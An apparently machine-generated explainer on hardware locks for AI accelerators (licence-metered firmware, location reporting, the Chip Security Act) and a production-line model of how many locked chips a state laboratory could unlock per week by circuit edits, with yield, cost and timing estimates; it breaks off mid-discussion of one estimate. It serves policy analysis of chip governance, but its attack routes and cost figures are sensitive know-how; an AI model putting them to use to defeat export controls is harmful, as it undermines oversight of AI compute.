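# How many governed AI chips could a state laboratory physically unlock, and how fast?

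## When must an attacker work on every chip?

AI accelerators are chips for the heavy arithmetic behind modern AI. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres. AI developers use them in large numbers. Meta, for example, trained one version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000. Because few companies can make accelerators, researchers and legislators have proposed using the chips as a point of control. A mechanism in each accelerator would report its use or location, or stop it from working without permission. A governed chip is an accelerator with such a mechanism, and unlocking it means making it do useful work without the required permission.

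Much of the interest in locking AI chips comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced accelerators to China, and Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around the restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A lock inside the chip would stay with it wherever it was taken. However, a state that holds the chip can open the package in a laboratory and work on the silicon directly. How much this weakens the lock as a control depends largely on whether the laboratory has to do the work once or repeat it for every chip.

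### What exists and what is only proposed

The expiring usage licence is a possible lock with an unusually detailed public design. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of an idea that Aarne et al. and Kulp et al. had proposed earlier. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a number that only the regulator holds. The chip stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.

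When the chip starts up, it checks for a licence that names that chip, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any it has used before. If it finds one, it records the serial number and adds the licence's allowance of clock cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until the owner supplies another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last six to eight days at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of current accelerators.

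All of this could be implemented in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip. The chip must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it must reject versions older than a stored minimum. Both protections are already fairly common. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100, one of its data-centre GPUs, has both, and guessed that a proof of concept would take about three months. Licences of this kind are still a proposal.

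Nvidia already offers location reporting and is extending its use. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require specialist GPU cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence system. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) linked the requirement to congressional questions about export controls. According to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*, Nvidia introduced the system in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, whose owners can use it to verify identity and location for US export auditors. Converge Digest describes the system as an open-source program that runs on the host server and sends back cryptographic checks and readings such as power draw and temperature. Nvidia judges location from such readings and from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging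 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), which limit how far a reply can have travelled.

None of these accounts mentions a chip that stops computing when the reports stop. An owner who does not mind being detected can apparently switch the software off, leaving nothing for a laboratory to unlock.

Licensing and location schemes can both use a key inside the chip. In a process called attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign data about its state, such as its firmware version. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so it can tell which chip signed the data. Nvidia's version uses its Confidential Computing feature, which shields a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), noted that Nvidia did not claim that this feature was secure against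 sophisticated physical tampering.

Stronger mechanisms exist only as papers and prototypes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, proposed chips that shut down or limit themselves outside an authorised area. The flexHEG design would give each accelerator a small processor to check the accelerator's work against agreed rules, and an enclosure to guard against tampering. A simple enclosure would only show afterwards that someone had opened it. A more ambitious one would have a tamper response, which automatically and permanently disables the accelerator before an intruder reaches the rules or the keys. Petrie and Aarne thought an outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version, at first with the simpler enclosure. They thought deployment might follow within two to four years if the version fitted easily into existing hardware.

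### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to this subject, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced accelerators and notify the government if they suspect that a prohibited user has them. It would not necessarily require the chips to have a lock. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

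Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims legal expertise but quotes the committee's text, which is fairly plain. The bill would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and it expressly includes periodic audits at the customer's site. Commerce would choose among these, and if it required only audits, a chipmaker could comply without changing the chip. The closest the bill comes to a real lock is an instruction to Commerce to study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

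Even the feasibility of tracking is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a House Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

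Supporters are now trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions of the defence bill under consideration in mid-October, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Senate version contained the Chip Security Act by 11 November, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). That month, lawmakers circulated revised wording, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

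Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described the bills as under consideration, and quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65%. No final text of the defence bill appears to be public as of 4 December 2026, so the final law may not use the March definition.

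### Finding an attack and repeating it

If someone does build a real lock, an attack on it would have two phases. In the identification phase, a team studies sample chips, finds a way past the mechanism and proves that it works. In the exploitation phase, people apply the attack to each further chip.

The attacker does identification once, however many governed chips it holds, but must repeat exploitation on every chip. If identification costs *I* and exploitation costs *e* per chip, unlocking *N* chips costs *I* + *N*·*e*, or *I*/*N* + *e* per chip. The first term dominates for a handful of chips but becomes very small for tens of thousands, when the cost per chip is close to *e*.

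Petrie and Aarne describe both phases in a scenario where a state openly breaks a treaty. The state might assign thousands of technical experts to look for flaws. If they found a flaw in the logic, the state could perhaps develop a method that worked across its entire fleet, whereas if they found one in the hardware, it could set up a systematic process for disabling the mechanism in one accelerator after another. The search might be equally long and expensive in both cases, so a high cost of finding a flaw is weak evidence that a lock will hold up at scale.

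### What the attacker has to repeat

| What gets past the mechanism | What the attacker repeats for each chip | Must the chip survive laboratory work? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw or secret common to all chips | Loading software or a licence file | That chip never enters the laboratory |
| A key unique to each chip | Extracting the key | Only if the attacker wants to compute with it |
| A change to a lock wired into the silicon | Making the change | Yes |

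An attacker gains most from a weakness that many chips share. Whoever stole the regulator's private key could write valid licences for every chip under the scheme. Stealing the manufacturer's signing key would be just as useful, because the thief could sign firmware that has no licensing in it and the chips would accept it. Petrie adds that the manufacturer might sign and release firmware with a mistake in it, which the owner of any chip last updated before that release could then exploit indefinitely. Partial remedies include requiring several regulators to sign each licence and, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, having each licence specify a minimum firmware version, so that an owner who skips a repair runs out of valid licences. The minimum version doesn't help if the flaw is bad enough to let the owner use the chip without a licence.

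Laboratory work can also reveal a shared weakness. If a team extracts from one chip a secret that every chip contains, it doesn't have to repeat the extraction, which may be delicate and slow. Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar weakness in one form of enclosure, where tampering corrupts the key that decrypts the chip's firmware, so the chip can no longer start. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, because the adversary would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

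An attacker cannot reuse one extracted key on other chips if each chip has its own key and that key protects something that also differs from chip to chip. The benefit of extracting a key depends on the design. In Petrie's scheme, the chip's own key signs reports about the chip, while licences depend on the regulator's key, of which the chip holds only the public half. An attacker who extracted the chip's key could forge reports and perhaps mislead the regulator into issuing more licences, but could not write a licence. In a design where the chip's key decrypts data that the chip cannot run without, extracting the key might unlock the chip outright. In both designs, the next chip has a different key, so the team has to repeat the extraction.

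A lock in the wiring leaves no secret to copy, so the attacker has to alter the hardware of each chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic on the chip itself would take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam (FIB), which cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale. Specialists call such a change to a finished chip's wiring a circuit edit. The edited chip must still run as an accelerator, and a current one gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat. If the work ruins a chip, the attacker loses its compute. Some designs would spread the lock over thousands of small blocks, which could multiply the edits needed.

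Sometimes the attacker repeats the work for each enclosure rather than each chip. Petrie and Aarne note that a large enclosure is quicker to design and deploy than a small one, but that a single breach then gives access to several GPUs. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators. If the only protection were an enclosure around each rack, an attacker with 10,000 chips would have to break into 139 enclosures. Adding a second barrier to each chip, a kind of layering Petrie and Aarne favour, would force the attacker to work on all 10,000.

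An attacker will take the easiest route. Petrie and Aarne list six kinds of attack on a flexHEG system, and only one is physical tampering with the components that enforce the restrictions. The others include firmware bugs, badly specified rules, backdoors added during design or manufacturing, and theft of the keys that authorise devices. The speed at which a laboratory can unlock individual chips therefore limits the attacker only if the designers have first prevented attacks that work on many chips at once. Petrie likewise gives top priority to protecting against attacks that someone could apply at low cost to thousands of chips.

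### One device or a million

How many chips an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, may need to compromise only one device that holds them. For evading licences, Petrie and Aarne speak of modifying thousands or millions of accelerators. A method that takes months and destroys nine chips in ten could be good enough for the thief, but it would be nearly useless to someone who wants to train models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 56 days on 2,048 GPUs, which was a small cluster even then.

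If a team destroys a chip while extracting its private key, it may still be able to use the key to impersonate the chip, and the regulator could keep receiving valid reports for a chip that no longer exists. Verification would have failed, but the team would have gained no compute. A successful key extraction is therefore poor evidence about unlocking unless the chip still worked afterwards.

The need for secrecy also limits how many chips an attacker can unlock. Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary, meaning one that has to avoid detection. It could trust only a few employees with the job, and under random inspection it could tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost, unless the tampering were very hard to see. A state secretly cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists but would still have to worry about inspectors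 and foreign intelligence. An enclosure that shows signs of opening provides much of the protection against both. It provides none against a state willing to break the rules openly, which is also the attacker that could run unlocking as an industrial process.

An overt adversary has another advantage under licensing, because its chips keep running on the licences it already holds. Petrie warns that owners could stockpile licences, and suggests that regulators ask for proof that old ones are used up before issuing new ones. Petrie and Aarne give three months as an example of a licence's duration. A laboratory could spend that time on identification while its chips kept running.

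### How the literature leaves the question

Petrie concedes that a firmware lock without extra hardware protection is open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and "could be difficult to reliably apply to thousands of AI chips". This judgement is not based on a measured rate, and the paper describes itself as a somewhat opinionated best guess. Petrie also writes that delicate hardware work would be much harder "for many actors", but a well-funded state laboratory is probably not one of them.

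A year later, Petrie and Aarne considered state attackers directly. They wrote that whether a hardware attack scales depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each modification takes, but they gave no numbers for any of these. They thought that nation-states can likely compromise the best enclosures now available, but that the marginal cost per device is difficult to estimate.

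They had little public evidence to draw on. When they wrote, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Little information about the four devices' defences was public, and nobody had publicly broken them, though someone had broken an older IBM model. All four protect cryptographic processors, which do not have the cooling problem of an AI accelerator.

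The missing cost estimate is a problem because the case for these mechanisms depends on it. Petrie and Aarne ask only for a lock whose cost of circumvention outweighs the benefit for most actors in most circumstances. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise aims to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, without claiming perfect security. Judging a lock against a state by either standard requires at least a rough estimate of how many chips a laboratory could unlock in working order in a given time, and how many it would ruin in the process.

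## How is a laboratory's weekly output calculated?

A laboratory that unlocks chips one after another works like a small production line, where chips go through several stages and some break on the way. Factory planners' standard arithmetic for weekly output therefore applies. It needs four inputs for each stage: the number of staff or machines, the hours each works in a week, the hours each chip takes, and the share of chips that survive.

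### Capacity and yield

A stage's capacity is the number of chips it could process in a week if it never had to wait for them:

*capacity = staff or machines × productive hours a week ÷ hours per chip*

The slowest stage, called the bottleneck, limits the output of the whole line. Seoul National University's teaching slides, *Understanding the Supply Process*, give the example of a hot-dog factory with six stages. The grinders can handle 8,800 hot dogs a minute, but the ovens can cook only 5,000, so the factory can make 5,000 a minute.

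A stage's yield is the share of chips that come out of it still usable, and the yields of successive stages multiply. If 90% of chips survive preparation and 70% of those survive editing, 63% survive both. According to *Little's Law in Production Systems with Yield Loss* (2019), a line's output is the number of units that enter it multiplied by this combined yield.

Because chips break along the way, later stages receive fewer of them, and the stage with the lowest capacity isn't necessarily the bottleneck. Multiplying each stage's capacity by its own yield and the yields of all later stages gives the number of chips a week that the laboratory could unlock if that stage were the only limit. The smallest of these numbers is the laboratory's weekly output.

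### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real laboratory. Technicians first prepare each chip, which includes removing the packaging to expose the silicon (decapsulation). The chip then goes to a focused ion beam (FIB) machine for the circuit edit.

| | Preparation | Circuit edit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or machines | 30 technicians | 10 FIBs |
| Productive hours a week, each | 35 | 120 |
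| Hours per chip | 8 | 6 |
| Capacity, chips a week | 131 | 200 |
| Chips that arrive each week | 131 | 118 |
| Yield | 90% | 70% |
| Chips that survive | 118 | 83 |

The thirty technicians have a total of 1,050 hours a week, enough to prepare 131 chips. About 118 survive preparation and go on to the FIBs, which could edit 200 a week. The laboratory unlocks about 83 chips a week, or 4,300 a year, and destroys about 48 a week during preparation and editing.

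If the laboratory bought ten more FIBs, it could edit 400 chips a week, but the technicians would still send only 118, so the output would still be 83. It could give up four of its original ten FIBs without lowering its output, because six can edit 120 chips a week.

Training more technicians would raise output until there were about 51 of them, when enough prepared chips would arrive to keep all ten FIBs busy and output would reach 140 a week. After that, extra FIBs would raise output but extra technicians would not. Seoul National University's slides also warn that adding capacity at the bottleneck may only move it somewhere else. Estimating this laboratory's output from its FIBs alone would give 140 a week, which is about 70% too high.

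The laboratory could also try to speed up preparation. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on how many cases a security process can handle with limited resources, includes a standard formula for the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If machines did half of the eight-hour preparation ten times faster, the total would fall only to 4.4 hours, because the other half would still take four hours. The technicians could then prepare 239 chips a week, and the FIBs would limit output.

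The same paper points out that investment can increase capacities, so a bottleneck need not be permanent. The figure of 83 a week applies to a laboratory of one size at one time. It would have to be recalculated for a state that spent two years training technicians.

### What each unlocked chip costs

Suppose the laboratory starts work on *n* chips, spends *w* on each, and unlocks a share *y* of them. The work costs *n*·*w*. The laboratory also destroys *n*(1−*y*) chips, each worth *V*. Dividing both costs by the *n*·*y* chips that it unlocks gives the cost per unlocked chip, beyond the price of the chip itself:

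*w*/*y* + *V*(1−*y*)/*y*

With *w* = $1,000, *V* = $30,000 and *y* = 0.63, the cost is about $19,200. Of this, about $1,600 pays for work and $17,600 for destroyed chips.

Manufacturers use a closely related measure called yielded cost, which Becker and Sandborn (2001) define in *Using Yielded Cost as a Metric for Modeling Manufacturing Processes* as cost divided by yield. It gives the effective cost of each good unit. Here that would be $31,000 ÷ 0.63, or about $49,200 per unlocked chip. Subtracting the chip's $30,000 price leaves the same $19,200.

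When destroyed chips make up most of the cost, an attacker should be willing to pay a lot for careful work. Bohn and Terwiesch (1999) found in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* that raising yield by eight percentage points in hard-disk manufacturing could outweigh a $20-an-hour rise in wages. In the chip example, raising the edit's yield from 70% to 78% would let the laboratory spend about $4,500 on each chip instead of $1,000 without raising the cost per unlocked chip.

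For a state that can still buy chips, perhaps from smugglers, *V* should be the price of a replacement, which may be well above the list price. If a state cannot get any more chips, the yield limits how much of its fleet it can ever unlock. At a yield of 63%, a fleet of 10,000 would provide at most 6,300 working chips, however long the laboratory took.

On the other hand, a locked chip may be useless to the state. If the state cannot sell the chip or get a licence for it, the state loses very little by trying to unlock it and failing. A high cost per unlocked chip might therefore do little to deter a state that already has many locked ones.

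### Several edits on one chip

The example treats the edit as a single step, but a real lock might require several edits to the wiring, each of which could ruin the chip. If each edit leaves the chip working with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of the chip surviving *k* edits is *p*^*k*.

At *p* = 0.99, ten edits leave 90% of chips working and a hundred leave 37%. A thousand would leave about one chip in 23,000. This steep drop is the main advantage of spreading a lock over many small blocks.

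Extra edits also take machine time. If each edit took an hour, a chip that needed 100 edits would occupy a FIB for 100 hours. The ten FIBs have 1,200 productive hours a week between them, so they could edit 12 such chips a week, and only about four would survive.

However, the formula depends heavily on the edits being independent, and manufacturers have found that a similar assumption can be badly wrong. In *A Clustered Yield Model for SMT Boards and MCM's*, Tegethoff and Chen (1995) studied Hewlett-Packard circuit boards. The usual yield formula had the same form as *p*^*k*, with one factor for each solder joint. For the largest board, which had 11,490 joints, it predicted a yield about ten times too low, because the faults were clustered on some boards and many others had none.

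Tegethoff and Chen proposed a different formula for clustered faults:

*yield* = (1 + *D*/*α*)^(−*α*)

Here *D* is the average number of faults per board, and a lower *α* means the faults are more clustered. With *α* = 0.4, the predictions were within 2% of the actual yield for two boards, but Tegethoff and Chen had used those same boards to choose *α*. For two other boards, one prediction was 5% too high and the other 35% too low, which was still much better than the old formula.

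If fatal mistakes in chip editing clustered as strongly as that, a hundred edits at *p* = 0.99 would leave 61% of chips working, instead of the 37% that *p*^*k* predicts. A thousand edits would leave 27% working, when the formula predicts almost none. There is no particular reason to expect edits to behave like solder joints from the 1990s. Still, a designer who relies on *p*^*k* to show that a lock with a thousand parts is safe could underestimate the share of chips that survive by a factor of several thousand.

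Chip failures could plausibly cluster in a laboratory. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) describes how one or several batches in a chip factory can have unusually low yields when equipment drifts out of control. A poorly adjusted FIB or an inexperienced operator might similarly ruin several chips in a row, while the laboratory's other chips survive at a much higher rate than the average.

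The attacker might also do better than *p*^*k* if a failed edit disabled only a small part of the chip. Accelerators contain many copies of the same circuits, and an attacker might accept a chip with a few dead copies. A hundred edits at *p* = 0.99 would then disable about one block in a hundred on each chip, on average, and nearly every chip would remain useful.

Dependence between edits can also hurt the attacker. If each edit weakens the chip a little, later edits are riskier. A value of *p* measured on chips with one or two edits would then make a hundred edits look easier than they are.

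### Downtime, repeat work and testing

The capacity formula should exclude time when a machine is broken or under maintenance. Georgia Tech's *Flow Rate & Capacity Analysis*, another set of teaching slides, does this by multiplying capacity by availability, so a machine with 90% availability provides 54 minutes of work an hour. In the example, the FIBs could lose a further 40% of their 120 hours before the laboratory's output fell. The technicians have no slack, so if illness and training took up 10% of their hours, output would fall by 10%, to 74 chips a week.

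Some chips may need a second attempt at a stage. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* allows for this by dividing a stage's capacity by the average number of visits each chip makes to it. If one chip in five needed a second full preparation, the average would be 1.2 visits and output would fall from 83 to 69 chips a week. If the same share went back to the FIBs, output would stay at 83, because the FIBs have spare hours.

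*Optimal Operating Policy for a Bottleneck with Random Rework* models how new jobs and repeats compete for time at the bottleneck. In the example, eight hours of a technician's time on a new chip yield an average of 0.63 unlocked chips. A four-hour repair is therefore worthwhile only if it has at least a 32% chance of producing an unlocked chip. Almost any repair to a $30,000 chip would look worthwhile on cost alone, but Bohn and Terwiesch warn that minimising cost can give the wrong answer about when to rework. The threshold would be lower if the laboratory were short of chips rather than technicians.

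In a third stage, the laboratory has to test whether each edited chip still computes correctly. If a test took 24 hours and the test benches ran all week, each bench could test seven chips, so the laboratory would need 17 benches to keep up with the 118 chips coming from the FIBs. With only ten benches, testing would be the bottleneck, and the laboratory could test 70 chips and would find about 49 good ones. Test benches are probably much easier to add than trained technicians, but testing each chip for a month would require hundreds of benches.

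Tegethoff and Chen's model allows for tests that report a fault that isn't there and tests that miss a real one. If the laboratory wrongly rejected 5% of its good chips, its weekly output would fall from 83 to 79. Missed faults wouldn't change the weekly figure, but some of the chips counted would fail later in the data centre.

These figures are averages. Even with steady working hours, chance could move the weekly count by about ten in either direction. On a real production line, working times also vary and machines break down. *Performance evaluation of a production line operated under an echelon buffer policy* (2019) notes that this randomness causes congestion and reduces output, so the simple calculation gives an upper limit.

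The difference is probably small in the example because the technicians always have more chips waiting and the FIBs have time to catch up. A stock of prepared chips between the two stages would help further. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) explains that larger stocks between machines increase production but cost money to hold. A hundred waiting chips would tie up $3 million, which a state could easily afford.

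Randomness matters more when two stages have similar capacities or when one of them is very unpredictable. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) lists a step with very low load among its ten worst bottlenecks because of erratic processing and repeat work. An edit that usually takes six hours but occasionally takes sixty could cause similar problems, even though the FIBs appear to have plenty of spare time.

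### Chips that fail in service

An unlocked chip adds to the attacker's compute only while it works. If 1% of the unlocked chips fail each week, the laboratory in the example would have about 3,350 working chips after a year, instead of 4,300. The number would eventually level off at about 8,300, when 83 chips fail each week and the laboratory unlocks just enough to replace them. In general, this ceiling is the weekly output divided by the weekly failure rate.

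Unmodified accelerators appear to last longer than that. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Even if a chip had died in every interruption, which is far too pessimistic, the failure rate would have been about 0.4% a week. No comparable figure for edited accelerators appears to be public.

Unreliable chips are a particular problem for training, because one failure can interrupt a job running on thousands of chips. At the rate Meta experienced, a cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would be interrupted about once a day. If edited chips caused ten times as many interruptions, there would be one about every two hours. The attacker might have to save its progress much more often, or use the chips for smaller jobs. A count of unlocked chips could therefore overstate how much training they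 can do, even if most last for years.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time in the two-stage example. It assumes that work still costs $1,000 per chip unless stated otherwise, although extra machines and staff would raise that cost somewhat if they stood idle.

| Change | Unlocked chips a week | Cost per unlocked chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | $19,200 |
| 20 FIBs instead of 10 | 83 | $19,200 |
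| 5 FIBs instead of 10 | 70 | $19,200 |
| 60 technicians instead of 30 | 140 | $19,200 |
| 15 technicians instead of 30 | 41 | $19,200 |
| 95% survive the edit instead of 70% | 112 | $6,300 |
| 35% survive the edit instead of 70% | 41 | $68,400 |
| Work costs $2,000 per chip instead of $1,000 | 83 | $20,800 |
| A chip is worth $60,000 instead of $30,000 | 83 | $36,800 |

Yield is the only input in the table that has a large effect on both speed and cost. Halving either the edit's survival rate or the number of technicians halves the output, but halving the survival rate also makes each unlocked chip more than three times as expensive. The cost of the work itself hardly matters unless chips become much cheaper or the yield gets close to 100%.

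Weekly output also depends on the step at which the laboratory loses chips. A chip that breaks during the edit has already used eight hours of the technicians' time, the scarce resource in the example. If the FIBs were the bottleneck instead, a chip that broke during preparation would use no FIB time, so better preparation would save chips and money without increasing weekly output. Becker and Sandborn similarly found that, in complex processes, improving the step with the lowest yield is not always the best choice.

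Errors in several inputs can combine to give a wide range of weekly output. If preparation took 16 hours instead of 8 and only 35% of chips survived the edit, the laboratory would unlock about 21 chips a week, and three FIBs would be enough. If preparation took 4 hours and 95% survived, it would unlock 190 a week, with all ten FIBs fully occupied.

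## How long does work on one chip take, and how often does it destroy the chip?

The hours and survival rates in the worked example were only illustrative. Public evidence on the real values comes mainly from circuit-edit laboratories and security researchers. Circuit-edit laboratories repair prototypes for chip designers, who supply the layout and need a working chip back. Security researchers extract secrets from chips whose layout they have to work out themselves, but they usually don't need the chip to survive. A state laboratory unlocking accelerators would probably start without the layout and would still need a working chip at the end, so its job would be harder than either of theirs.

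### Where the time goes

An accelerator usually comes soldered to a circuit board, with a large cooler on top. Repair workshops regularly take graphics processors off their boards, but the heat required can warp the package or damage the memory inside it. The laboratory may not need to take the package apart as well. According to ASM International's *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), the summary of a conference tutorial, technicians can edit finished modules and then run them in a test socket or a complete system.

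The technicians next have to expose the silicon. Large processors generally lie face down in the package, so they often work through the back of the silicon and have to thin it first. Thinning is slow because carelessness can crack the chip or damage the transistors.

The FIB operator then has to find the right place among billions of transistors. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), a note for customers, explains that circuit-edit laboratories line up the designer's files with features visible on the chip. Mistakes at this stage can ruin the chip. *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*, an article by the FIB maker Thermo Fisher, warns that an operator who opens the chip before lining it up may do so in the wrong place.

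A laboratory without the design files would have to reconstruct the relevant part of the layout from sample chips. That could take months, but it would be part of the identification phase. On each further chip, the operator would only have to line up the machine.

During the edit, the operator cuts wires and lays new ones. The hard part is recognising when the beam has gone through one layer and stopping before it damages the next. Copper wiring is difficult to remove evenly, and a bad cut can leave a break, a short circuit or a current leak. EAG says the machines are not entirely automated and the operator's experience is critical. Some chips also have hard coatings that slow the operator down, because working too fast would build up enough electrical charge to damage the chip (Anderson 2020, *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook).

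Finally, technicians seal the surface, refit the cooler and test the chip. A wrong connection should show up quickly, but a transistor the beam has only weakened may fail after weeks of running hot.

### What circuit-edit laboratories report

EAG claims in its note that an edit takes "a matter of hours" and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, whereas manufacturing a corrected batch of wafers takes six to eight weeks and costs $5 million to $10 million. EAG also reports successful edits at the 7 nm scale, for customers still developing their chips. These are advertising claims, and they cover edits ranging from a single cut to more complicated rewiring.

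The same note describes perhaps the closest public parallel to the exploitation phase. Once a fix works on one prototype, EAG can copy it onto "hundreds" more devices for testing and for customers. An older version, EAG Laboratories' *Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable*, which discusses chips at 28 nm and beyond, gives the number as a "handful or tens". At six hours each, 300 copies would take 1,800 hours, or 15 weeks on one FIB running 120 hours a week.

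A batch of a few hundred is still far short of 10,000. But a chip designer has little reason to order 10,000 edited chips, because the corrected wafers would arrive first, so the lack of very large batches in this trade is only weak evidence that they are impossible.

Success rates are harder to estimate. *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023), a beginner's guide by a Thermo Fisher employee, warns that even experts sometimes fail, but that could mean a success rate of 99% or 50%.

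Thermo Fisher's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* reports that placing tiny needles on the circuits raises the success rate of physical failure analysis from under 5% to over 90% on the most advanced chips. Success here means finding the defect, so these figures don't measure how many chips still work afterwards.

A state laboratory might do better or worse than the circuit-edit trade. It would repeat the same edit thousands of times, whereas most circuit-edit jobs are new. Its operators would learn which mistakes destroy the chip, and its engineers could build fixtures and automate some steps. A 2023 guest column in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* called for more automation in a related job, removing a chip's layers with an ion beam, to increase throughput without lowering the success rate. It also said that the effect of these beams on transistors was not well documented.

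On the other hand, circuit-edit customers can choose where to make a change and can often drop a fix that looks too risky. Their edited chips also don't have to last long. According to ASM International's tutorial, for many basic revisions, edited units work essentially like the revised product, but the revised product replaces them within weeks or months. A state that wanted to train models on its unlocked chips would need them to last considerably longer.

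### Reading a key from a small chip

The most detailed recent figures for probing come from an attack on the RP2350, a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller. The chip stores secrets in antifuses, tiny memory cells that record a bit when a high voltage breaks down an insulating layer. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) showed that they could read the antifuses with a focused ion beam (FIB).

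They estimated that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to work out the method on practice chips, then one to two days for each target chip. In a companion paper, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) divided the time per target chip into one day of preparation and a few hours on the FIB. They described the chance of damaging a chip before reading it as small, but expected a real attacker to obtain several samples.

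The equipment is easy to rent. A FIB costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, according to the white paper, while EAG's older note gives $1 million or more for one suited to circuit edits. Renting one from a university costs around $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. The University of Washington charges $200 an hour for the machine and $165 an hour for staff. At those rates, eight hours of preparation by staff and four hours on the FIB with an operator would cost about $2,800.

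The work destroyed the chips, however. To read the antifuses, Zonenberg and colleagues stripped off the wiring above them, and they did not have to avoid damaging the rest of the chip. The RP2350 is also a much easier target than an accelerator. It has an area of 5.5 square millimetres and is made on a 40 nm process, several generations older than those used for current accelerators.

The RP2350 case shows how wrong estimates can be before someone finds a good method. The supplier of the memory had claimed that its contents were "virtually impossible" to detect by physical attack. An earlier trade article assumed that slicing through and imaging each antifuse would destroy a whole chip, so reading a chip with 800,000 antifuses would take 800,000 chips. Zonenberg and colleagues thought a few dozen chips would be enough even with that method.

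A commercial laboratory quoted slightly over $3,000 per sample for slicing, and Zonenberg and colleagues calculated that extracting a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. The method they found instead is more than a hundred times cheaper. An attack that looks too expensive at the start of the identification phase may therefore be cheap by the end.

Identification can take much longer on chips with better defences. In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky defeated a certified Infineon security chip after months of work that included FIB edits, according to a blog post by the company Tangem, *How Hard Is It to Hack a Secure Chip?* Rose says in a forum answer, written partly from memory, that such work destroys many samples. If identification used up 50 accelerators worth $30,000 each, the loss would be $1.5 million, a small sum for a state.

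Sometimes identification fails altogether. Between 2000 and 2005, Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor inside a tamper-sensing enclosure. They found exploitable flaws in the software that most of its users ran, but never worked out how to attack the hardware.

### Happel's estimate and the replies

The main public estimate for editing an accelerator comes from Jonathan Happel, whose company, TamperSec, develops protective enclosures for AI hardware. He posted it as jonathan h in an online discussion called *Putting the "verifier" on the same chip as the GPU*. The person who started the discussion had heard from engineers with experience at Apple and Intel that even a state would find it hard to change a chip's logic without breaking it, and asked how much it would cost to do this to all the chips in a data centre.

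Happel replied that the work would probably cost less than $1,000 per chip. He estimated that a single modification would take under an hour of focused ion beam (FIB) time, rented at $100 to $350 an hour, plus about a day of preparation if the laboratory did one chip at a time. He took the preparation time from the RP2350 paper and gave no source for the estimate of FIB time.

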